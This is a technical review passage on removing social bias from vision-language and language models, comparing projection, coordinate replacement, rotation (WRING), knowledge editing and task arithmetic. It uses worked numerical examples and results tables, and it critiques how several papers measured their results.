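Every score improved, but by very different amounts. The gains were clearest when Janus described images. Its gender skew was 0.22 before the edit, which means that a group's share of a label was typically wrong by a factor of 1.25. The edit reduced this factor to 1.13. For age, the factor fell from 1.49 to 1.26. BAGEL's age skew hardly changed. Lin, Yuan and colleagues give no error ranges, and their 2,000 test images include only about 16 for each combination of concept and race, so small differences in the race scores mean little.

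The generated images remained heavily skewed after the edit. Janus's gender score of 0.37 corresponds to a split of roughly 82 to 18, compared with 88 to 12 before. Even the balanced benchmark, in which the prompts assign a demographic group to each picture, reached only 0.46, so either Janus did not follow some of the instructions or DeepFace misclassified some of the faces.

Text-to-text gains were tiny, and Janus's perplexity rose 15%, from 7.74 to 8.91. The balanced prompts also raised it, to 8.61, so part of the increase may reflect less clichéd writing rather than damage to the model. BAGEL's perplexity on this task stayed at 11.5.

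Some other methods did better than OmniDebias at describing images. Cheng and colleagues' fine-tuning method reduced Janus's skew to 0.02 for gender and 0.03 for race, though it left age at 0.34. However, it was trained on correct labels from the same collection as the test images. An edit adapted from FairImagen, a debiasing method for image generators, is a more informative comparison. It projects the weights in the same way as OmniDebias, but it removes the directions that separate demographic groups and has no step to preserve knowledge of the attributes. It also adds noise and acts at only one layer. In Janus, it left less skew than OmniDebias for race (0.15) and age (0.14), but more for gender (0.19). In BAGEL, it increased the race skew from 0.25 to 0.34. OmniDebias was more consistent, but these results don't show that preserving the average shift was the reason.

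### An attribute the edit had not targeted

Lin, Yuan and colleagues left socioeconomic status out of the search for bias directions, then tested whether the edit affected socioeconomic bias anyway. Descriptions of wealthy and poor people in the same job became slightly more alike in both models. In a separate test, they used CLIP to judge how wealthy the people in generated images looked. The differences between demographic groups fell from 0.0095 to 0.0088 in Janus and from 0.0101 to 0.0091 in BAGEL.

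These changes only weakly support a shared bias, because an edit that made all descriptions more generic would also bring the texts closer together. Removing the same number of random directions would test this explanation, but the published ablations instead vary the number of directions and how they are merged.

### The fine-tuned version

OmniDebias also has a version that trains the model instead of projecting its weights. Its loss is the share of each activation's squared length that lies in the bias subspace, averaged over layers:

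loss = average of ‖Pᵀh‖² / ‖h‖²

For the activation h = (4, 1) and the bias direction (0, 1), the loss is 1/17, or about 0.06. For the activation (4, 0), it is zero. The method finds the bias directions again at the start of each of five passes through the data, so unlike a single projection, it can follow a bias that moves during training.

In Janus, fine-tuning did better than the stored projection on the text-to-text tests for race and socioeconomic status, and perplexity rose only to 7.87. The projection did slightly better on gender and race when the model described images. Lin, Yuan and colleagues didn't fine-tune BAGEL, because its image generator would have required changes to the method.

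### Projecting CLIP's text embeddings

In a dual-encoder model, researchers can edit the final image and text vectors without changing the encoders. The arithmetic is closely related to a weight edit. The last step of each CLIP encoder multiplies by a stored matrix, so they could multiply a fixed projection of the output into that matrix.

Chuang, Jampani and colleagues (2023), in *Debiasing Vision-Language Models via Biased Prompts*, projected only the text vectors. They used the vectors for prompts such as "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female" as the columns of a matrix A. Because these columns aren't at right angles, the projection takes the more general form

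I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ

They found this unreliable because a few prompts describe an attribute only roughly. Their calibrated version also shrinks the difference between the vectors for paired prompts such as "a photo of a male doctor" and "a photo of a female doctor". For a single pair whose vectors differ by d, it divides the part of a text vector along d by 1 + λ‖d‖². They set λ to 1,000, so if ‖d‖² is 0.1, the divisor is 101 and about 1% of that part remains.

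The calibrated projection halved the gender MaxSkew in CLIP ViT-B/32, from 0.206 to 0.102, when the FairFace portraits were searched for words such as "evil" and "smart". In the larger ViT-L/14, the gender MaxSkew barely changed (0.206 to 0.200), but the race MaxSkew fell from 0.768 to 0.461.

### Replacing single coordinates

Selective Feature Imputation for Debiasing (SFID) changes individual entries of a vector instead of looking for directions. In *A Unified Debiasing Approach for Vision-Language Models across Modalities and Tasks*, Jung, Jang and Wang (2024) trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to predict gender from a model's vectors. They selected the 50 entries that contributed most to the predictions. For every input, SFID replaces these entries with fixed values, their averages over examples whose gender the classifier predicted with low confidence.

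Geometrically, this is a projection along 50 coordinate axes followed by the addition of a constant vector. The choice of constant affects how much skew remains. In XVLM, another dual-encoder model, filling the coordinates with zeros left a retrieval skew of 0.22, while filling them with the averages left 0.04. Filling them with random noise cut classification accuracy from 55.7% to 42.9%.

Jung and colleagues tested CLIP ViT-B/32 on FACET's 52 occupations and reported an average gap of 11.6 percentage points between men and women. Their formula compares how often each gender receives a label, but that difference can't average more than 3.8 points across 52 labels. The reported gap must be a difference in the share of people labelled correctly, which is how their text describes it. SFID reduced the gap to 10.2 points with almost no loss of accuracy. Retrieval skew fell from 0.172 to 0.074,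 although it varied widely between runs.

### The case for directions over coordinates

In *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that SFID looks for bias in the wrong form. They tested three of SFID's assumptions on CLIP ViT-B/32, whose vectors have 512 coordinates, using the 100 most important coordinates for each attribute.

SFID works best if different attributes use different coordinates. But gender shared 37 of its top 100 coordinates with race and 31 with age, while age and race shared 20. The researchers call this severe entanglement, though two random sets of 100 would share about 19.5, so the overlap between age and race is about what chance would give. SFID also needs the same coordinates to matter in new data. The top 100 for gender on FairFace and on FACET had only 40 in common, about twice as many as expected by chance.

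Finally, after SFID replaced 100 of the 512 coordinates, a linear probe could still identify gender with 94.0% accuracy, down from 94.7%. The remaining 412 therefore carry nearly all the same information about gender, which is the strongest argument against trying to remove it by replacing a few coordinates.

Zhao, Li and colleagues propose an alternative, Subspace Projection Debiasing, which trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction the classifier uses, and repeats. Their main tests remove five directions. They then add back a constant, the average of uncertain examples along the removed directions. This gives everyone the same value along those directions and slightly improves accuracy. Removing five gender directions lowered the probe's accuracy to 67.7%. Their conference slides describe probe accuracy as approaching chance, which would be 50%.

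This method removes the attribute, whereas OmniDebias tries to keep it. In the two-dimensional example, a gender classifier would mainly use the first axis, where men and women differ by 4 in both occupations. Removing that axis leaves gender differences of +1 for CEOs and −1 for nurses. If the data contain equal numbers of CEOs and nurses, these differences cancel out on average, so the next linear classifier finds no gender difference. The method could then stop after removing useful knowledge of gender but not the stereotype.

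The results suggest that removing much more gender information doesn't necessarily reduce biased outputs much further. The table compares the two methods on CLIP ViT-B/32.

| Method | Gender accuracy of probe | FACET gap (points) | FACET accuracy | Retrieval skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 11.6 | 52.2% | 0.172 |
| SFID | 94.0% | 10.2 | 52.1% | 0.074 |
| Subspace Projection Debiasing | 67.7% | 9.9 | 51.3% | 0.070 |

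The differences in FACET gap and skew between subspace projection and SFID are well within the reported variation. Subspace projection did somewhat better in Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator. For prompts that didn't specify gender, the more common gender's average share fell from 83.3% to 78.7% with subspace projection and to 81.6% with SFID.

### Removing bias from images and text together

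The two encoders in a dual-encoder model may have different biases. *Joint Vision-Language Social Bias Removal for CLIP* (Zhang, Guo and Kankanhalli, 2024) measured how strongly each encoder linked pairs of concepts. It found a significant association between gender and science in the text vectors but not in the image vectors. The image vectors did show a significant link between men and careers. Changing only one encoder's vectors, or removing the same coordinates from both, can therefore make images and text match less well.

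Their method trains a small module to estimate the biased part of a vector, then subtracts this estimate from both image and text vectors. CLIP's own weights stay the same. During training, one loss makes the estimated biases in matching images and texts similar. Another makes texts that differ only in the attribute, such as "a male dancer" and "a female dancer", match images in the same way.

To combine fairness and usefulness in a single number, Zhang and colleagues propose Alignment and Bias Level Evaluation (ABLE):

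ABLE = 2 / (1/accuracy + 1/e^(−MaxSkew))

ABLE is the harmonic mean of accuracy on ImageNet, a general image classification test, and a fairness score that equals 1 when MaxSkew is 0. For CLIP ViT-B/16, the method reduced gender MaxSkew on FairFace from 0.218 to 0.080, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 68.3% to 68.1%. ABLE rose from 73.9% to 78.4%. On FACET's full-body photographs, which the module hadn't been trained on, MaxSkew fell much less, from 0.478 to 0.446.

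ABLE can hide large losses in accuracy. A method that eliminated the skew in ViT-B/16 but cut accuracy to 58.6% would leave the model's ABLE unchanged. The score also favours more accurate models. The unmodified ViT-H/14 has an ABLE of 80.1%, higher than the debiased ViT-B/16's, although its gender skew on FairFace is more than twice as large.

### Removing only part of a direction

In *A Closed-Form Solution for Debiasing Vision-Language Models with Utility Guarantees* (March 2026), Lian, Hu and colleagues identify a flaw in projecting out whole prompts. Suppose the vector for "a male doctor" is (3, 1) and the vector for "a female doctor" is (3, −1), where the first axis stands for "doctor". The two vectors span the whole plane, so removing both also removes "doctor". The difference between them, (0, 2), contains only gender, so the paper's method uses differences instead.

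It also removes only part of the component along these directions. Each vector in CLIP's shared space has length 1, so it can be written as an attribute part of length a and a remaining part of length b, with a² + b² = 1. The method reduces a to a smaller value α and lengthens the rest to compensate:

new vector = α × (attribute direction) + √(1 − α²) × (remaining direction)

Setting α = a changes nothing, and setting α = 0 gives a full projection. Lian and colleagues derive a formula for α that balances the two goals. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.8, the formula gives α = 0.24, and the new vector has a cosine similarity of 0.92 to the original, compared with 0.80 after a full projection. For any value of a, the formula keeps between 38% and 50% of the attribute component. The guarantee in the title covers the cosine similarity to the original vector, and they acknowledge that it doesn't guarantee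 accuracy on any particular task.

They compared their method with several earlier ones on CLIP ViT-L/14. The FACET gap is the average difference between men and women in the share labelled correctly. F1 accounts for both missed and false labels, and recall is how often the right picture appears among the first five results.

| Method | FACET gap | FACET F1 | Flickr30K gender skew (× 100) | Flickr30K recall |
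|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.9 | 70.8 | 20.3 | 91.0% |
| Prompt projection | 9.0 | 68.6 | 14.1 | 84.4% |
| Calibrated prompt projection | 9.2 | 69.3 | 14.3 | 85.3% |
| SFID | 9.3 | 69.2 | 13.6 | 86.8% |
| Closed-form method | 8.3 | 70.7 | 11.8 | 90.4% |

Of the four debiasing methods in the table, the closed-form method performed best on every measure, and the two prompt projections lost the most recall. The researchers also tested PRISM, which trains a projection, and CLIP-clip, which deletes coordinates. PRISM did slightly better than the closed-form method on the FACET gap (8.1), and CLIP-clip did slightly better on skew (11.7). SFID didn't reduce the FACET gap here, although Jung and colleagues had found an improvement with a smaller CLIP model. Even the closed-form method reduced the FACET gap only a little. In the occupation with the largest gap, the difference fell from 49.8 to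 47.5 points.

Full removal also made images less likely to show the gender a prompt asked for. One test applied the methods to the text vectors of Stable Diffusion v2.1 and used the five gender-specific prompts whose images matched the requested gender least often. Prompt projection reduced the share of matching images from 75.4% to 53.4%, while the closed-form method kept it at 74.6%. Both methods balanced the images for neutral prompts about equally well.

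The closed-form method can't become a single weight edit. It uses GPT-5 to write male and female versions of each query, so the direction it removes changes with the query.

### Removing one direction throughout LLaVA

Ratzlaff and colleagues' run-time method for LLaVA-1.5 is easier to convert into a weight edit. To find the direction, they subtracted the model's average activation on ordinary examples from its average on 1,000 examples that led it to comment on people's race or appearance. This gave 32 candidate directions, and they chose the one that worked best on five test cases, a very small sample for that choice.

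During a run, they remove this one direction u from the residual stream at every layer:

r′ = r − uuᵀr

Because u is the same everywhere, projecting it out of every matrix and vector that writes to the residual stream would have the same effect as projecting it out at run time, but permanently. Run-time projection avoids the risk of missing one of those matrices or vectors.

The large drop in mentions of race came with little loss of accuracy. GPT-4o judged that 64.3% of the descriptions of real photographs matched the picture, compared with 64.5% before. But the intervention also made the model less likely to use "coat" and "professional" when listing keywords for a person, so the direction probably carries more than race. The experiment counted mentions of race and appearance, so it doesn't show whether the model's judgements about people became less stereotyped.

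## Can a stereotype be overwritten like a fact or subtracted from the weights?

A projection deletes directions from a model's weights. Knowledge editing instead writes a new answer into an MLP layer, while task arithmetic trains a copy of the model to be more biased and subtracts the resulting change from the original weights. Researchers have tested these two methods mainly on text-only language models, or on VLM tasks unrelated to social bias. Of the experiments below, only the one by Kavuri and colleagues tries to reduce a social bias in VLMs.

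### An MLP layer as a store of facts

Developers first used knowledge editing to update facts. *BiasEdit* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of updating a language model's answer for the principal conductor of the Berlin Philharmonic from Simon Rattle to Kirill Petrenko.

ROME, a widely used method, treats an MLP layer as a lookup table. The numbers that the layer's neurons compute for one input form the key k. A stored matrix W turns the key into a value, Wk, which the layer adds to the residual stream. To change a fact, the editor first searches for a value v* that makes the new answer likely. It then looks for a new matrix W′ that solves

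minimise ‖W′K − WK‖² subject to W′k* = v*

Here k* is the key for the fact, and the columns of K are keys from a large sample of ordinary text. The constraint gives k* its new value, and the least-squares term keeps the values of all the other keys as close as possible to what they were. The problem has an exact solution:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk*)(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*), with C = KKᵀ

Suppose keys have only two entries, k* is (1, 1), and C has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so ordinary keys lie mostly along the first axis. The row vector that multiplies v* − Wk* is then (0.1, 0.9). The edit changes the output for the key (1, 1) by all of v* − Wk*, but it changes the output for the common key (1, 0) by only 10% of that and for the rare key (0, 1) by 90%, so most of the change falls along the axis that ordinary inputs seldom use.

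ROME makes one such edit in one layer. MEMIT, its successor, makes many edits at once and spreads them over several layers. MEND trains a small network that converts the gradient from ordinary fine-tuning into a weight change.

Three tests have become standard. If f is the original model and f′ the edited one, then

reliability = share of edited questions x for which f′(x) is the new answer

generality = share of rephrased questions x̃ for which f′(x̃) = f′(x)

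locality = share of unrelated questions z for which f′(z) = f(z)

In the orchestra example, the edited model should name Petrenko when a user words the question differently, and it should still give 1882 as the orchestra's founding year.

### Why a stereotype is harder to overwrite

Most questions about the conductor mention the orchestra by name, so they produce similar keys. A stereotype, however, is a tendency over many inputs. A VLM that mistakes female doctors for nurses does so in photographs with different faces, clothes and rooms, so there is no reason to expect one key to represent them all.

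A stereotype also has no single correct answer that an edit could write in its place. For the sentence "Girls tend to be more ___ than boys", Xu and colleagues want the model to assign equal probability to "soft" and "determined". The edit must lower one probability and raise the other by the right amount. If it goes too far, the model acquires the opposite bias.

A debiased model should keep some differences between groups. Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and Mitigating Social Bias Knowledge in Language Models*, point out that a model shouldn't consider "mom" and "dad" equally likely to give birth. They still write a stereotype like a fact, with a subject ("Mom"), a relation ("is more likely to") and an object ("take care of the child"). Fact-editing tools can then be used on stereotypes, but each triple covers only one statement about one group.

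### Editing biased sentences one at a time

*Potential and Challenges of Model Editing for Social Debiasing* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is the main early test of these tools on stereotypes. The researchers took pairs of sentences from StereoSet, a stereotype benchmark, and kept those for which LLaMA-2-7B gave the more biased sentence a higher probability. They then edited the model to make the less biased sentence more likely. The edit target was the rest of the sentence after the subject, about ten tokens, compared with one or two for a typical fact.

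The table shows the results when the model received a single edit. GPT-3.5 had written three paraphrases of each sentence.

| Method | Edited sentence beats the biased one | Edited sentence also beats all paraphrases of the biased one | Paraphrases of the edited sentence win too | Unrelated predictions unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 95.8% | 94.6% | 5.0% | 97.4% |
| MEMIT | 94.2% | 88.2% | 3.1% | 98.8% |
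| MEND | 91.7% | 81.4% | 6.2% | 96.7% |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 40.0% | 44.0% | 1.7% | 97.3% |

Fine-tuning one layer often failed even on the edited sentence. The other three methods had excellent reliability and locality, but their edits barely generalised. They made the edited sentence very likely but did little for other sentences with the same meaning. The test of generality is strict, because every paraphrase of the less biased sentence must be more likely than every paraphrase of the biased one, in at least nine comparisons. A score of 5% therefore doesn't mean that the edit helped only 5% of the paraphrases. *Generalizable Model Editing Could Be More Than Direct Generalization* (2026) reports that MEMIT also overfits when it edits facts in newer models such as Llama-3.1 and Qwen-3.5.

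Removing a stereotype would take many edits, and the weight-editing methods became less reliable as edits accumulated. As Yan and colleagues edited hundreds of sentences, the methods' success rate on sentences already edited fell towards 40%. The model had initially preferred the biased sentence in every pair, so choosing at random would succeed about 50% of the time.

On CrowS-Pairs, a separate set of sentence pairs, a neutral model prefers the stereotype 50% of the time. ROME lowered the score from 66.9 to 47.5, and MEMIT lowered it to 42.1. Yan and colleagues count MEMIT's result as the best, although 42.1 means the model now leans against the stereotypes. ROME's score is closer to 50, but it may reflect damage to the model, because a model that could no longer tell sentences apart would also score about 50. ROME also lowered accuracy on WinoGrande, a reasoning test with two options per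 question, from 69.1% to 50.1%, which is about what guessing would give.

Yan and colleagues tried to reduce the damage by editing only the most informative words in each sentence. When they edited by simple fine-tuning, this raised the success rate after all 929 edits from 40% to 71%. But only 9% of unrelated predictions stayed the same, and the edits carried over to paraphrases in only 3% of cases.

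### Methods built for stereotypes

Later methods aim for equal probabilities instead of a single target answer. Chen and colleagues add a small two-layer network beside one MLP layer and train only that network. Their loss is the gap between the probabilities of a stereotyped statement and its counterfactual, plus penalties for changing the model's other predictions. To choose the layer, they run the model on a prompt about "dad", replace one layer's activations with those from the same prompt about "mom", and measure how much of the stereotyped prediction returns.

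In BERT, this search picked the last layer, which was also where the added network worked best. BERT's preference for gender stereotypes fell from 60.3% to 51.2%, and on paraphrases from 59.2% to 50.8%. ROME and MEMIT left the preference at 60.0% and 59.6%, as one would expect if each of their edits has little effect beyond its own sentence. The method was less successful in Llama-2-7B, where the preference fell from 66.3% to 55.7%. It also changed about a fifth of the model's predictions on common-sense statements about social groups, which should have stayed the same.

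Xu and colleagues train small networks to produce the weight changes, as MEND does. One loss term is zero only when the model treats the stereotyped and counter-stereotyped sentences alike, and a second penalizes changes to its predictions for nonsense such as "more fish than boys". Editing reduced Llama 3 8B's preference for gender stereotypes from 72.3% to 49.2%, but it also reduced how often the model preferred a meaningful sentence to a nonsensical one, from 95.8% to about 82%.

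These scores mostly measure reliability, because the networks compute each edit from the test sentences. To test generality, the researchers replaced the key words with synonyms. The original models showed little gender bias on the reworded sentences, with scores between 45% and 53%, so the edit had little to remove. In Mistral-7B, the edit moved the gender score from 48.2% to 58.2%, away from neutral. The gender score improved in only one of the four models, Llama 3. Its three scores after editing match those in the main test to within 0.01 points, which may be a copying error.

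### Editing what a VLM knows about an image

For a VLM, an edit should also hold for other pictures of the same thing. In *Can We Edit Multimodal Large Language Models?*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2023) therefore tested generality with rephrased questions and newly generated images. They tested locality with unrelated questions, some with images and some without. One of their examples is a model that calls a barrier a ladder.

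The vision module was harder to edit than the language model. In BLIP-2, MEND produced the new answer 99.4% of the time when it changed the language model, but only 65.2% when it changed the vision module. This matters for social bias because the image encoder may be where a model first links a woman in a white coat to nursing. An edit to the language model can correct the answer without changing the image features that led to it.

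High scores on such tests can also be easy to get. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *MMKE-Bench*, note that plain fine-tuning of LLaVA reached 99.6% reliability on an earlier benchmark and 95.5% on new images. Their harder benchmark has 2,940 pieces of knowledge and, like the earlier one, tests portability, which is whether the model can use the new knowledge to answer related questions. None of the five editing methods was best on every criterion, and visual knowledge was especially hard to edit.

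Debiasing requires something close to portability. If an edit stops a model from calling a female doctor a nurse, it should also affect the model's answer when someone asks whether she can lead the surgical team. *Evaluating Cultural Knowledge Editing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found portability of only 7 to 28% across the methods and models it tested, and most answers to the related questions did not change after the edit. Fine-tuning a component ahead of the language model improved portability for images by just two to five percentage points over fine-tuning the language model itself. A possible reason is that information about what the picture shows becomes available only in layers after those that recall facts.

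An edit can also depend on the wrong part of a picture. In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that an edited model may answer correctly on the original image but rely on incidental context such as the background. For example, an edit made with a photograph of a female doctor in a hospital corridor might fail on a photograph of her in a car park.

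*Do Text Edits Generalize to Visual Generation?* (2026) found that edits that succeeded in a model's text often failed to change the images it generated. Even in the best settings, the success rate for images was about an eighth to a quarter of the rate for text. A model edited to write about nurses without assuming their gender might still draw them as women.

In *Edits Without Abilities* (Hennara, Hreden and colleagues, 2026), an AI model, Claude Opus 5.5, edited the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small VLM, without gradient training, to improve tasks such as reading documents and handwriting. Its edits cut the character error rate on English documents by up to 46%, mostly by correcting the format of the output. They hardly changed what the model could read, and no edit to the vision encoder or the connecting layer survived in any of the twelve runs. In five of the six tasks, suppressing a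 wrong token also promoted the next wrong one. The same could happen with a stereotyped label, since lowering the probability of "nurse" doesn't ensure that "doctor" takes its place.

None of these multimodal studies measured social bias. They suggest which difficulties a debiasing edit would face, but not how often it would fail.

### Subtracting a biased copy

Task arithmetic needs no target answer for each input. Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, define a task vector as the difference between a model's weights after and before fine-tuning:

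τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original

To remove a behaviour, they fine-tune a copy of the model to show more of it, then subtract a multiple of the difference from the original:

θ_new = θ_original − λτ

Suppose a model has just two weights, (0.50, 0.20), and fine-tuning on stereotyped examples changes them to (0.70, 0.10). The task vector is the change, (0.20, −0.10). With λ = 0.5, the edit subtracts half of this vector from the original weights, giving (0.50 − 0.10, 0.20 + 0.05) = (0.40, 0.25), so each weight moves in the opposite direction to the biased training.

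The method assumes that if adding the vector strengthens a behaviour, subtracting it weakens that behaviour. But the vector also contains everything else the copy learned. If the stereotyped examples were all short captions of faces, subtracting the vector may make the model worse at captioning faces.

Subtraction can nevertheless be quite selective. Ilharco and colleagues used it to make CLIP ViT-L/14 forget eight image classification tasks, such as recognising traffic signs. Average accuracy on these tasks fell from 64.8% to 19.0%, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 75.5% to 72.9%. Subtracting a random vector of the same size lowered ImageNet accuracy equally but left accuracy on the eight tasks at 60.9%. In GPT-2 Large, subtracting a vector derived from toxic comments cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%.

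*Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (Dige, Singh and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to stereotypes. They fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B on StereoSet's stereotyped sentences and on hostile comments, then subtracted 0.6 times the task vector. The model's preference for stereotypes on CrowS-Pairs fell from 66.7% to 58.8%, about halfway to neutral. Its perplexity rose only from 8.79 to 8.89, and its accuracy on common-sense tests, including WinoGrande, fell slightly. ROME had brought the same model closer to 50%, but its accuracy on WinoGrande fell to chance, so the improvement from subtraction is smaller but more credible. CrowS-Pairs wasn't part of the training data, which is some evidence that the effect carries over to new sentences.

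### Changing one encoder at a time

In *Freeze and Reveal*, Kavuri and colleagues tested whether gender bias in a VLM comes mainly from the image encoder or the text encoder. They changed one encoder while keeping the other frozen, then measured the gap in pronoun accuracy between men and women on VisoGender. They counted the encoder whose change closed more of the gap as the more biased one. They tested CLIP ViT-B/32 and PaliGemma 2, whose "text encoder" is its language model.

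They mainly used counterfactual data augmentation, which here means fine-tuning on celebrity photographs that contradict stereotypes. The table shows the gender gap, with average accuracy in brackets.

| Part fine-tuned | CLIP, one person | CLIP, two people | PaliGemma 2, one person | PaliGemma 2, two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 (94%) | 0.30 (56%) | 0.33 (63%) | 0.45 (68%) |
| Text side | 0.05 (94%) | 0.17 (57%) | 0.01 (99%) | 0.07 (75%) |
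| Image side | 0.00 (97%) | 0.08 (58%) | 0.03 (40%) | 0.18 (56%) |
| Both | 0.00 (97%) | 0.07 (63%) | 0.01 (97%) | 0.10 (81%) |

In CLIP, fine-tuning the image encoder closed more of the gap. In PaliGemma 2, fine-tuning the language model closed more of it, while fine-tuning the image encoder made the model much less accurate. A variant that used about a third of the data gave the same ranking. The researchers conclude that the image encoder is the more biased part of CLIP and the language model is the more biased part of PaliGemma 2.

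CLIP's reported starting gap of 0.30 on pictures of two people is doubtful, because the original model's accuracy was 41% for men and 65% for women, a gap of 0.24. The image encoder still does better with the smaller figure.

Fine-tuning one component may help most even if the bias comes from another one. PaliGemma 2's language model has 2.5 billion weights and its image encoder has 0.5 billion, and Kavuri and colleagues offer this difference as an explanation. A larger component may have more capacity to learn the task, including how to compensate for bias elsewhere. The training data are also very different from the test. Whether a face is labelled stereotypical depends on features such as a beard, a fringe, glasses or a smile, and the data contain nothing about occupations. But the captions do contain pronouns, so some of the improvement may come from practice at matching pronouns to faces.

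Kavuri and colleagues tested task vectors only on CLIP. They fine-tuned copies of the model on stereotypical faces, then subtracted about 12% of the resulting weight change from the original. On pictures of one person, accuracy fell from 94% to 46% when they edited the text encoder, to 43% for the image encoder and to 17% for both. The gender gap grew in all three cases, reaching 0.57 for the text encoder. One likely reason is that fine-tuning on stereotypical faces with correct pronouns also trains the model to recognise gender, so subtracting the vector removes that ability.

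This is weak evidence against task vectors in general. The researchers chose the strength of the subtraction with a random search for high accuracy and a small gap. The search range included settings that leave the model almost unchanged, and any of those would have scored far better on this test. Either the search used data unlike VisoGender or something else went wrong. A repeat of the experiment would be useful if it reported results for a range of strengths, as Dige and colleagues did for language models.

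### Adding a vector for each group

Task vectors can also affect fairness when nobody is trying to subtract a bias. Gomezjurado Gonzalez, Naganuma and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Task Arithmetic*, trained classifiers for hate speech, toxic comments and age. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on the data for each demographic group, then added all the resulting vectors to the original:

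θ_new = θ_original + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … )

The models were text-only language models and an image classifier, not VLMs. In the hate speech test with LLaMA-2-7B, the merged model was fairer than an ordinarily fine-tuned one for five of seven gender groups, but for only three of eight racial groups. For gender, accuracy peaked at a λ of about 0.2, where the gaps between groups were relatively large. Above 0.3, the gaps shrank and accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary fine-tuning.

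The researchers also derive a limit on the demographic parity gap:

gap ≤ 2L Σ |λ_g − 1| × ‖τ_g‖

Here λ_g is the weight on group g's vector, and L limits how quickly the predictions can change with the weights. According to this formula, groups with long task vectors are the most sensitive to the choice of λ. But the derivation assumes that a merge with equal weights has no gap, so it can't show that merging makes a model fair.

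Adding one group's vector to an already fine-tuned model had mixed effects. The vector for men reduced the average gaps between gender groups. The vector for women raised accuracy for trans women but tended to worsen fairness scores for men. The vector for Native Americans left overall accuracy about the same but widened the gaps between racial groups.

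## Does removing one bias strengthen another?

CLIP compares vectors by angle, not length. Suppose a text vector of length 1 has a component of 0.6 along a gender direction, 0.64 along a race direction and 0.48 along a direction for everything else. Projecting out gender leaves (0, 0.64, 0.48), which has a length of 0.8. Rescaled to length 1, it becomes (0, 0.8, 0.6). Its similarity to the race direction has risen from 0.64 to 0.8, although the edit removed only the gender component.

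### When the increase is guaranteed

Gerych, Parent and colleagues (2026), in *Wring Out the Bias*, derive the general rule. They define the bias of a query vector v between two groups as

bias = cos(v, d₁) − cos(v, d₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are vectors for the groups, such as Black and white people. If a projection removes the part r from v, then

bias after = (‖v‖ / ‖v − r‖) × bias before + overlap term

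The fraction is greater than 1 whenever the projection removes anything. In the example it is 1/0.8 = 1.25. The overlap term depends on how similar r is to d₁ and d₂, and it can add to the increase or cancel it. It is zero if the removed subspace is at right angles to both. An increase is therefore guaranteed if each concept occupies its own linear subspace, the subspaces are at right angles, and the query already has some bias on the other concept. The right-angle assumption is realistic for race and gender because the average similarity between their directions was at most 0.026.

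In an image search, rescaling the query multiplies every picture's score by the same number, so it doesn't change the order of the results. Removing gender from the scores does change the order, because race and the other content then decide the ranking. Experiments are needed to find out whether this makes the top results more racially skewed, because the formula can't predict it. Rescaling does matter when CLIP chooses between several labels for one picture, because each label's vector may grow by a different factor.

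### Rotating instead of removing

Gerych and colleagues' alternative, Weighted Rotational Debiasing (WRING), keeps the vector's length the same. It starts with one vector per group, for example the average vector of pictures of men and that of pictures of women. These span the subspace to be changed. WRING splits the query into the part r inside this subspace and the rest, then looks inside the subspace for a vector w of length 1 that is equally similar to every group. Finally, it replaces r with a vector of the same length along w:

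v′ = v − r + ‖r‖w

In the example, gender can be given two axes, one for men and one for women, so that the query is (0.6, 0, 0.64, 0.48). The vector w is (0.71, 0.71, 0, 0), and the result is (0.42, 0.42, 0.64, 0.48). The query is now equally similar to men and women, and its similarity to the race direction is still 0.64. Its similarity to any other direction at right angles to the gender subspace is also unchanged, but its similarity to a direction that overlaps with the subspace can still rise or fall.

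WRING requires group vectors that aren't exact opposites. If the model represented women as the reverse of men along a single axis, no w would exist.

### How well WRING works

The researchers tested three CLIP models on faces from FairFace, celebrity photographs from CelebA and pictures of dogs. They removed one bias, such as gender, and measured the change in another, such as race. They scored bias as the largest difference between a group's share of the top results and its share of the whole dataset. The scores below are in percentage points. The averages weight the three datasets equally, so a third of each figure comes from the dog pictures, where breed and background replace gender and race.

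| CLIP model | Target bias before | After projection | After WRING | Change in other bias, projection | Change in other bias, WRING |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | 13.5 | 4.7 | 4.5 | +20.8% | −1.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | 16.7 | 4.8 | 4.8 | +26.7% | +0.4% |
| ViT-L/14 (LAION-2B) | 14.5 | 4.0 | 4.4 | +5.3% | +1.6% |

Both methods removed about the same amount of the target bias, but projection had larger and much less predictable side effects. In the most striking case, on CelebA, removing racial bias from ViT-L/14's searches for words about behaviour changed gender bias by 20.5 points under projection and 0.5 under WRING. The researchers report only the size of these changes, but gender bias started at 17.7 points and can't fall below zero, so projection must have increased it. CLIP itself assigned the race labels for CelebA, which makes this result less reliable.

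SFID, which replaces single coordinates, had small side effects but hardly reduced the target bias. WRING and projection were just as ineffective when the researchers defined the groups with text prompts instead of pictures, so in practice WRING needs a set of pictures labeled by group.

Other tests were less favourable to WRING. When CLIP classified hair colour in CelebA, removing gender bias with WRING narrowed the accuracy gap between men and women from 17.0 to 9.2 points but widened the gap for skin tone from 5.3 to 8.9. Projection widened the skin-tone gap less, to 6.4. On a set of clothing photographs, removing colour bias from the LAION-2B model with WRING lowered its accuracy at finding tops from 81% to 63%. The averages in the table exclude this dataset, which was the only one whose concepts clearly overlapped, with a similarity of up to 0.23.

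### Can the rotation be stored in the weights?

WRING changes vectors after CLIP has computed them and does not edit the stored weights. MIT News reports in *Solving the "Whac-a-mole dilemma"* that the method is limited to CLIP-style models for now, and that Gerych considers generative models the next step.

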